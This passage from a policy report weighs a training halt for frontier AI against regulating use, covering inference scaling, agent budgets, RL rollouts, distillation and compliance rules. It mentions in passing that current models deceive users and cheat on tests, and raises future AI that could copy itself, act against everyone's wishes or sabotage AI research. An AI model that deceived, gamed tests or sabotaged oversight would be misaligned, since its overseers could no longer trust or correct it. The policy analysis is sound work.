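0.985 × 0.975 × 0.955 ≈ 0.917,

so the chance of a catastrophe is about 8.3 percent. With a halt it is 1 − 0.995^3, or about 1.5 percent.

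The danger from existing models might grow during a halt, for instance because people build better tools around them. If it doubles each year, the three-year total with a halt rises to about 3.5 percent. Applying the same growth to the case where training continues brings that total to about 10.2 percent.

| Invented scenario | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
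| Training continues, danger from existing models doubles yearly | 1.5% | 3% | 6% | 10.2% |
| Halt | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Halt, danger from existing models doubles yearly | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3.5% |

In the example, the halt is much safer because new models bring most of the danger, as premises 1 and 2 assert. Someone who rejects those premises would use different numbers and could get the opposite result. But the example does show that a halt can be worthwhile even if existing models become steadily more dangerous.

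It also assumes that every developer obeys the halt. If half the added danger came from developers outside the halt, and the danger from existing models stayed constant, the three-year total would be about 4.9 percent.

A more serious omission is what happens from the fourth year on. If developers then train the same models, with the same added dangers of 1, 2 and 4 points, the total risk over six years is about 9.7 percent. It would be the same if the three dangerous years had come first and the three years at 0.5 percent had followed, because the order of the years doesn't change the product. A temporary halt lowers the total only if people use it to make the later models safer. If safety work during the halt cut the added dangers by half, the six-year total would fall to about 6.3 percent. Any argument for a temporary halt therefore depends mostly on Premise 4.

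### Should governments regulate use instead?

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject much of this reasoning. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing products, people's decisions to adopt those products, and their spread through society. It argues that a more capable model changes the world only after the later steps, which are slow. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and sums up the policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

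They accept that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change. They address misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, arguing that an attack has to pass through several steps after the model has helped, and that society can defend against it at each one. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Governments can also help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix their weaknesses to cyberattacks. These measures work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

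For years, security researchers have had automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person can, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted the tools, and software became safer. By contrast, the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

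Kapoor and Narayanan also think that restricting AI itself would fail. Adversaries can match frontier models within months, and open-weight models are only months behind. To maintain control, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit the movement of researchers. One breakthrough that made training cheap could then undo these controls, and a society that had neglected its other defenses would suffer more. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* similarly argues that the world may have lost the power to stop AI's advance but can still govern how people use it.

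Rules that keep a finished model from the public lose their force when a competitor releases a similar one a few months later. Advocates of a halt can argue that it would avoid part of this problem, because nobody could copy a stronger model that was never trained. Competitors could still match the best existing models, but they would have to break the halt to surpass them. This argument applies only to a global halt, since foreign developers could keep training under a national one.

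The two sides also have different catastrophes in mind. Screening DNA orders helps against a person who wants to make a pathogen. It is much less clear which downstream step would stop an AI that acted against everyone's wishes, could copy itself, and was better than its opponents at finding software flaws. Resilience is not enough if such systems are possible soon, but if they are decades away, a halt would give up a great deal to prevent attacks that less drastic measures could stop.

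A government could halt training and build resilience at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that giving defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities can help, and they describe how poorly the US government has funded and coordinated resilience. A halt would give it time to do better. But their warning about cheap training still applies, and the efficiency gains that Patel and Han measured suggest that training may become cheap gradually, without any single breakthrough.

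### What would the world give up?

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If stronger models would bring such cures sooner, a halt would lead to deaths that matter as much as those it might prevent. Existing models can still help with medical research during a halt, and if Narayanan is right that AI spreads slowly, much of their benefit has yet to arrive. That would prevent some of the deaths caused by the delay but not all of them, particularly if the halt lasts for decades.

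Better models could also improve safety. Amodei argues that AI can be among the "best tools for defending against AI that's built carelessly or used maliciously" (quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In the invented example, suppose that new models immediately removed all the danger from existing ones but still added their own 1, 2 and 4 points. The three-year total with training would be 6.9 percent, still well above the 1.5 percent with a halt. The halt would be worse only if existing models posed a danger of more than about 2.3 percent a year. The defensive argument is therefore strongest for someone who thinks that today's models are already very dangerous.

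Safety researchers might need better models too. If the models of 2023 were poor guides to later systems, the models of 2026 may be equally poor guides to those of 2030. Scher and colleagues agree that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in more advanced systems, but they see this as a reason to halt training, because humanity might not recover from a failure in such a system. The disagreement is partly about how much researchers can still learn from today's models. These models deceive users and cheat on tests despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, so researchers still have plenty of unsolved problems to study in them.

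### What if today's models are already dangerous enough?

A training halt would then leave the main danger in place, and it might lead governments to think they had dealt with it. It would also freeze the defenders' models at their present level while attackers learned to use the same models better. But continued training would not withdraw the existing models either, and it would give stronger ones to attackers as well as defenders. Which side would benefit more probably differs by field. A company can repair a software flaw within days of finding it, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, so a stronger model might help defenders on balance in computer security and attackers in biology.

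A government could also restrict use by ordering companies to limit access to the models on their own servers or shut those models down, but it could not do this with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

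## How much more capable can a finished model become?

In the previous section's invented example, the danger from existing models doubled each year during a halt. Whether that is realistic depends on how much more capability people can get from a model whose weights no longer change. They can use more compute on each task (inference scaling), build better software around the model, or run more copies of it.

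### Getting more from the same weights

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes, so letting it write more before it answers gives it more computation. A reasoning model working on a geometry problem may try one method, get an impossible result such as a negative length, and switch to another method. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models good at this. Users can then adjust the amount of reasoning without changing the weights.

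Another way to get more from a finished model is to have it attempt a task many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a task one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. But someone has to recognize the right answer, which is easy for a password, since it either opens the account or doesn't, and hard for a medical diagnosis.

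Agent software gives a model tools and lets it act on the results. For example, the model can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the faulty line. The software can also summarize earlier work when it becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the model can continue for hours.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares these methods on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, with 15 hard programming tasks and equal token budgets:

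| Method | Solved with 1,000 tokens | Solved with 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 60% | 73% |
| Best of several attempts | 80% | 78% |
| One agent that tests and revises its work | 58% | 93% |
| One copy proposes, another reviews | 62% | 91% |

With 20,000 tokens, the methods that used feedback solved at least 97.8 percent of the tasks, while longer reasoning and repeated attempts leveled off well below 100 percent. Fifteen tasks are too few for small differences to be reliable, but the advantage of feedback is large.

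In that experiment, a second copy of the model did not clearly raise the success rate. Copies help more when the work can be divided among them. Each copy is no more capable, but together they finish sooner. If one copy can check ten files of a large program for flaws in an hour, a thousand copies can check all 10,000 files in that hour, while a single copy would need about six weeks.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives an extreme example of what extra computation can do. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had a professional-level rating of 3,055 when its finished network chose moves without looking ahead. When the same network guided a search through possible continuations, the rating was 5,185. Under the standard rating formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. Search works unusually well in Go because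 the program knows the rules exactly and can test any move without risk.

The idea of improving a model after training is older than reasoning models. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues collected many cheap ways to do this, although some, such as fine-tuning, count as training in this report.

### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Toby Ord set out what this means for the law in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He offered a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

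effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference.

By this rule, using ten times as much inference compute on a task improves the result about as much as using five times as much pretraining compute, since 10^0.7 ≈ 5. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The exponent rises to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would be well under the EU's threshold and exactly at the MIRI treaty's ceiling, but it would perform like a model above California's threshold.

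In February, Ord wrote that inference scaling could "derail" governance by training compute. In the October revision, Ord says more mildly that it complicates the use of thresholds. Ord points out that models with a lot of training can use inference scaling too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training. Existing methods also tend to reach a plateau, where more compute no longer helps. But companies were already extending the range over which more compute helps. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

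The cost of inference limits how much of it most users can get. If each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model, so a company with millions of customers can't give them all that much, though someone who wants only a few answers can use it. Ord mentions a factor of 100,000 for a small number of important tasks, and notes that someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons may need only a few answers.

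Caparelli Piochi goes further in *The Inference Gap* and considers training-centered governance already outdated. A single agent task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with long reasoning. The paper's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 although its training compute was below the EU's threshold. This shows that training compute predicts capability poorly, but it doesn't establish that inference caused R1's performance, because DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning and more efficient training methods.

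Ord was writing about laws that use a threshold to decide which models need scrutiny. A halt has a different problem. It can stop a developer from training a new model above the ceiling, but the frontier models that already exist get the same boost from a much higher starting point. If Ord's rule held without any plateau, 10,000 times more inference would make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP perform like one trained with almost 10^29. A great deal therefore depends on where the plateau is. (Ord also describes how developers could train new models on the outputs of inference-scaled ones, which is a separate problem for a halt.)

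### A test on public results

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checks Ord's argument against public test results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work in August, during a fellowship with the MIRI team that drafted the treaty. The analysis combines scores and token counts from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It mainly covers four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each.

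On every test and in every half-year's models, the gains shrank as the number of tokens grew, and beyond some point the scores stopped rising or fell. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before their scores leveled off, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

Models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training by a factor of ten requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or a factor of 25. The two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the one to two orders that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier, and Ord's rule also gives 1.4,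 since 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4.

This exchange rate holds only over a certain range. On a chart of training compute against inference compute, the line joining combinations that give the same score is shaped roughly like an L. Near the corner, a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. Along one arm, the model has too little training to reach the score with any amount of inference, and along the other, it has so little inference that more training barely helps. The data are just dense enough to show these shapes. On the long-document test, for instance, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as those trained with 10^24 to 10^25.

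Two of OpenAI's open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison because the company released them on the same day. OpenAI used about nine times more compute to train gpt-oss-120b than gpt-oss-20b, and the larger model scored higher at every setting. Which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder tests, so on the tasks that matter most for catastrophic risk, extra inference seems to be a poor substitute for training. But each estimate of the gain from extra tokens rests on only two settings per model.

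The analysis weakens Ord's more alarming example, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would probably plateau long before it could make good use of 10,000 times more inference. The analysis is much less reassuring about frontier models. Most of its curves join the best scores of different models, so they don't show how one finished model improves with more compute. Scores also can't exceed 100 percent, so a curve has to flatten near the top even if the model is still becoming more useful on harder work. Ruiloba Portilla also acknowledges that the data are sparse, that the training figures for most closed models are estimates, and that the analysis leaves out repeated attempts with selection.

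### What larger budgets do for agents

Tests that follow one model through a long task address some of these gaps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run several on hacking. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens for each attempt in AISI's tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Older models leveled off sooner. An average attempt at the full budget cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

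In July, AISI expressed the effect of a larger token budget in terms of a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that new models doubled the horizon every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that pace, the same increase would take about 13 months of new models.

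The 14-hour figure is rough, because AISI had warned in May that its tasks were too short to show how quickly reliability falls on longer ones. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also points out that an agent needs more tokens for a longer job, just as a person needs more hours, without becoming more skilled. AISI's data fit this pattern. The tokens an agent needs rise steadily with the time a person would need, from millions for an hour's task to billions for a week's. Part of the increase from 2 hours to 14 therefore comes from letting the agent run long enough to finish.

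Users can already buy 50 million tokens, so much of this capability exists now and would not be a new danger during a halt. But a government that had judged existing models safe on the basis of short tests would have underestimated the models it was leaving in use. For example, no model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

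Outside hacking, the gains vary widely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than usual on five other tests and averaged the gains:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
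| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the token budgets were already large. Performance on them rose by about 25 percent when the budget increased from 1 to 10 million tokens, according to AISI's July article. HealthBench performance does seem to have leveled off, since it barely improved with hundreds of times more tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain differed greatly between models.

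McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers to each task and gave credit if any of them was right. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Most people who ask a hard question can't give the model such feedback, but hackers often can, because an attack on a computer either works or fails.

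*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger inference budgets raised agents' scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a defensive test where agents investigate attacks recorded in security logs. On BOTS, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the crucial clue. This is a reason to doubt that extra inference would help attackers and defenders equally. But two tests can't settle whether attackers generally gain more, and defenders also look for flaws in their own software, a task that resembles Cybench more than BOTS.

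More tokens also don't make up for much weaker weights. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of analog circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the normal time on TerminalBench, and the smaller open models leveled off at lower scores. It also found that most of the gap between agent programs came from speed, since a model in a slower program solved nearly as many tasks when given enough time. If this is generally true, better agent software mostly helps models solve tasks faster and only slightly increases how many they can solve.

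The newest models benefit most from large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested leveled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at higher budgets. All ten models in the hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Evaluators commonly report a model's score at its plateau, but METR (2026) notes that this is undefined if the score never levels off. A halt now would leave in use the models whose limits are least well known.

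### Cheaper and more plentiful inference

The cost of getting a given result from AI is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell about 73-fold a year, but other ways of averaging the same data give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found a slower fall across five tests, about 13-fold a year since 2023. In one of Roodman's examples, repeated in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026), OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for about $0.0004 a question.

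Luna is a new model, however, and a halt would prevent anyone from training its successor. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of compute, so most of the decline must come from better models and software rather than cheaper hardware. During a halt, newer chips and more efficient ways of running the same weights would continue to lower prices, but probably by far less than 13-fold a year.

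The supply of inference would keep growing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI) estimates that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of it could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. None of that growth requires training a new model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models, or about 1.9 billion based on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

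A halt would add to the supply, because chips used for training could run models instead. If the hypothetical company in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure moved all its capabilities research compute to serving customers, it would have more than four times as much compute for them. But demand might absorb the increase and keep prices up. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

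More inference raises the total risk even if no copy becomes more capable, because it allows more attempts at misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 100,000 attempts causes a disaster. With 10,000 attempts a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or 9.5 percent. With 4.6 times as many attempts, it is 37 percent. Rare faults in agents that nobody is misusing add up in the same way. Lower prices also bring in people who couldn't afford to try. In an Epoch AI test, the open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

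The calculation treats attempts as independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not. If a safeguard stops one copy, it will probably stop many others that try the same thing, so the true chance may rise more slowly than calculated. But a method that gets past the safeguard will work on all the copies at once. Defenders can use the extra inference too, for example to check more software for flaws before attackers find them.

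### Do frozen weights mean frozen danger?

They don't, but they probably make the danger grow more slowly. By Ord's rule, if users put a whole year's 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity into doing the same tasks better, the gain would roughly match that from multiplying training compute by 2.9. Ord cites an estimate that developers increased pretraining compute about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and the earlier estimate of algorithmic progress (a doubling every nine months) adds a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together, these are equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 12.6 a year. Inference alone would therefore advance capabilities at around 40 percent of the old pace (about 0.46 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 1.1 when training continued).

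Even 40 percent is probably too high for ordinary use over several years, because people would use much of the new capacity for additional tasks and the models would eventually plateau. Moving the training chips to inference would add a one-time gain of similar size.

The estimate is too low for a determined attacker. A state or a well-funded criminal group can spend 1,000 times more than usual on one target without waiting for world capacity to grow. At AISI's average price, a 50-million-token attempt costs about $10, so a thousand attempts cost $10,000. If the model fails every time, the money is wasted. But if it succeeds on average once in 500 attempts, a thousand attempts have about an 86 percent chance of producing at least one success, which the attacker can use if it can tell which attempt worked.

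A halt therefore protects much better against abilities that existing models lack than against those they have but use unreliably. Letting gpt-oss-20b think for a year would not make it a superhuman AI researcher. For the strongest current models, it is harder to say which abilities are missing and which are only unreliable, because their scores on many of the most important tasks were still rising when the tests stopped.

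## Which uses of inference feed back into training?

A finished model's outputs can help train another model or a new version of the same one. Companies use inference this way when they have their models attempt practice tasks, write training data and run experiments. If a training halt permitted every kind of inference, much of the work of building a stronger model could continue, because the halt would ban only the step that changes the weights.

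### Reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the cycle that a developer repeats when it trains a reasoning model by reinforcement learning:

1. The developer chooses a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems.
2. The model makes several attempts at each task. Each attempt is a rollout, and producing it is inference.
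3. A grader scores the attempts. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code. Where no program can judge the work, another model often does, so scoring can be inference too.
4. The training program changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
5. The new weights go to the chips that produce rollouts, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times, scoring 1 for each of its two successes and 0 for each of its six failures. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A common method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each success about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts had failed, every value would be zero and the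 model would learn nothing from them, although they took as much computation to produce.

Only the weight update is training in the strict sense, and it can take a small share of the chip time in reinforcement learning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on its first open-weight model and produced more than 100 million rollouts. For each chip that updated the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips ran inference. Pretraining had taken 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or less than half as much chip time. Rollouts and other inference therefore used more than half of the chip time in the two stages combined.

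Two papers on speeding up reinforcement learning report similar proportions. *ROSE* (2026) proposes producing rollouts on chips that also serve users. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a small run on four servers, in which the training server spent much of its time waiting for rollouts.

| Source | What it measured | Share for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies cited by Gholipour and colleagues | Time per cycle | About 70%, 85% and over 90% |
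| Gholipour and colleagues | Time per cycle | 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning |
| *ROSE* | Total training time | Over 70% |
| *FlashNext-RL* | Servers | 75% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Chips | About 80–84% |

Some developers use very little reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 chip-hours for it out of about 53,000.

The shares in the table would also be different if measured in FLOP. By the rule of thumb from the first section, writing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on every token, rollouts account for only a quarter of the operations. They still take most of the chip time because a model writes its tokens one after another, which leaves much of each chip's capacity idle, but can train on a whole attempt at once. Discarding attempts raises rollouts'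 share of the operations, to 57 percent (8 of every 14) if the developer trains on one token in four. Whether rollouts count as training therefore matters greatly for a cap on shares of chip time, such as Larsen and Dean's, and rather less for a ceiling in FLOP.

A government could count rollouts as training. Ord notes that inference during training already counts towards the EU's threshold. The rule would require detailed record-keeping, because generating rollouts looks like ordinary inference. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), for example, describes producing rollouts with standard software for serving models to users. A company would need job logs like those that Larsen and Dean propose, and an auditor would have to trust or test them. A later section considers whether inspectors could tell the difference without the company's help. The rule would also need an exception for safety tests, which resemble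 rollouts because a model attempts tasks and a grader scores them. Otherwise, a company would use up its training allowance by testing its models.

A separate limit on post-training, like the one in the MIRI treaty, would cover large reinforcement learning runs even if rollouts didn't count. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its weights for each token. If its rollouts averaged just 10,000 tokens and Reflection trained on each once, the updates alone took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the treaty allows. But such a limit treats all post-training alike. Reflection also used reinforcement learning to make Beam safer, and under a tight limit that work would compete with coding improvements for the same allowance.

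### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually the stronger model, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can also be its own teacher.

Ord explains how extra inference can let models learn from their own outputs. A model that thinks about a problem at length, or attempts it many times, produces better answers than it normally would. The developer keeps the best answers and trains a successor to give answers of that quality quickly, so the gain becomes permanent and no longer requires extra inference on every task. The successor then thinks at length as well, from a higher starting point, and its best answers train the next model.

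DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. DeepMind then trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen. Within 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It improved for 40 days, or about 1,160 rounds, before leveling off.

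Every game of Go has a clear winner, so the results always showed which of the program's games had gone well. Ord doubts that language models can improve as much. The gains might level off after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model, or the method might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any company use the full cycle successfully on a language model, although reports suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 on the outputs of o1.

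Later evidence shows that developers routinely use the parts of this cycle. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that leading models need synthetic data to reach the best performance, and that strong models now write better example answers at scale than most people can. Reflection had AI agents remove features from working programs so that Beam could practice rebuilding them, while other models checked that the tasks were fair. It also used distillation to merge several specialized versions of Beam into one. Reinforcement learning is a short version of Ord's cycle, because it uses a model's better attempts to update that model's weights.

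Beam was still improving when its run ended. It solved 35 percent of the tasks on a software engineering test about four-fifths of the way through and 41 percent at the end. Its score on a test of finding obscure facts on the web rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before Reflection had trained it on any search tasks, so training on other tasks helped somewhat with search. But that test also has definite right answers, so it doesn't show that the gains extend to work that is hard to check.

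None of this shows a long series of general-purpose models that keeps improving as AlphaGo Zero did, with each model trained on the best output of the one before. Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of such a series in public data and found only conditions that would favor one. Developers are building smaller models and training them on more text than would be most efficient if training were the only cost. The finished models are cheaper to run, so synthetic data is cheaper to produce. But data on released models can't show what a company does with its models internally.

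Whether the teacher is better than the student matters for a halt, because plain copying mainly spreads existing abilities to weaker models. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, observes that a student's performance is largely limited by its teacher's, so developers at the frontier may need reinforcement learning to go further. To exceed the best existing model, a developer needs extra inference and a reliable way to pick out the better answers.

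The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) already explain when this work counts as training under the AI Act. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The guidelines exempt publicly available synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. This exemption does little harm in a disclosure law, but it would be a larger gap in a halt, because public data can still be very useful for training.

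A distilled model's training compute also includes that of the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If a halt adopted this rule, any model distilled from a frontier model, however small, would exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. That would stop Ord's cycle completely. It would also ban cheap copies that pose no new danger, including small models trained on a larger model's judgments to screen a company's requests for misuse.

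Neither rule prevents a company from generating data during a halt and keeping it for later training. Lifland and colleagues regard this as one of the biggest weaknesses of a pause that leaves inference running.

### Fine-tuning, continual learning and memory

Even a single update to the weights is training, so a halt needs a rule for very small amounts of it. Fine-tuning often takes less than a thousandth of the compute used in pretraining, and much of it is harmless or useful. A limit on each run would allow any number of small runs, so the limit should apply to the total for a model and everything derived from it. The European Commission already adds up compute this way when a developer starts from existing weights. But under a single ceiling, even the smallest repair to a frontier model would be illegal because the model already exceeds the ceiling, which is a good reason for a separate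 post-training allowance. Limiting the total also requires someone to keep an up-to-date record of which models derive from which, and this is impractical for open-weight models that strangers have downloaded.

The definition of a weight change also needs care, because a law that covered only changes to the original weights would miss two ways of training a model. Developers often fine-tune a model by adding an adapter, a small set of new trained numbers that works alongside the original weights and changes the model's behavior without altering the original file. In another method, the training program adjusts a string of numbers that the model reads as part of its input. The law would do better to cover any stored numbers that a training program adjusts to improve a model's outputs.

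In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing as it learns from its work. A simpler method is to collect records of a model's use and train the next version on them. Applied Compute (2026) sells a service that trains open models, runs them for users and can "bring everything they encounter in production into the next run." A request to such a service is inference at first but may become training data a few weeks later.

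A ban on training with customer outputs would break this link. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to train on customer data or other records of outside use, and not to buy AI-generated data from anyone else. Otherwise, compute set aside for customers could still contribute to a company's next model. The ban would reduce profits and would also remove one way to make models safer, which is to train them on faults that tests missed but real use revealed. An exception for repairs would preserve some of this benefit, but repairs are hard to distinguish from improvements.

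Written memory can improve an agent's work without changing its weights. An agent that works on a company's software for a week can note which fixes failed and read the notes the next morning. Ansari includes persistent memory among the additions that can turn a modest model into a powerful agent.

A training halt should probably still allow written memory. People can read and delete the notes, and the model can use only as much as it can read at once. A rule that counted notes as training would also cover a chatbot's record that a customer is allergic to nuts. But notes can make agents more capable, which is a reason to test agents with the memories they have built up, since a test with an empty memory could underestimate them. Notes that a developer uses to train a model are training data like any other.

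### Existing models as AI researchers

Existing models already do part of the work of developing AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how AI agents prepared many of Beam's programming tasks. They read the source code, worked out which other software each task needed, wrote the tests that would grade Beam's attempts, and used trial runs to correct their mistakes. METR guesses that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that models also contribute a good deal to frontier research.

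Companies could keep using models to design better training methods during a halt, because this work changes no weights. They can save the methods until the halt ends. They can also use them immediately in any training runs that remain legal, which makes a fixed compute ceiling less restrictive.

Testing such ideas doesn't always require a large training run. Patel and Han's comparison of recipes and datasets used a budget of 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which the MIRI treaty would start requiring approval. Some methods that work at that scale fail at the frontier, and researchers might not find out which until they could train large models again.

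The need for larger experiments may limit how much AI systems doing research could discover under a halt. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as a product of investment in compute. From this and past trends, they derive that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete grows in proportion to compute. If they are right, restricting compute for experiments would also slow the discovery of algorithms, whether humans or AI systems did the research. But their model assumes that better software alone can't sustain ever faster progress, so it can't be used as evidence that AI systems doing research would fail to achieve this.

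One way to restrict this work is to limit which models may do it. Lifland and colleagues suggest a minimum age of nine months. While training continues, this rule would let the public use each model before it helps build the next, and would delay the point at which a model capable of sabotaging AI research could do so. Under a full halt, however, the rule would no longer exclude any existing model nine months after the last training run. A halt would instead need a fixed cut-off date or a fixed level of capability. Lifland and colleagues think that one country acting alone could sustain a fixed level only if it were fairly high.

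Any such rule also takes the best models away from safety researchers unless it exempts them. Lifland and colleagues would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would give them up if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it had been doing AI research, which the group considers feasible with some practice.

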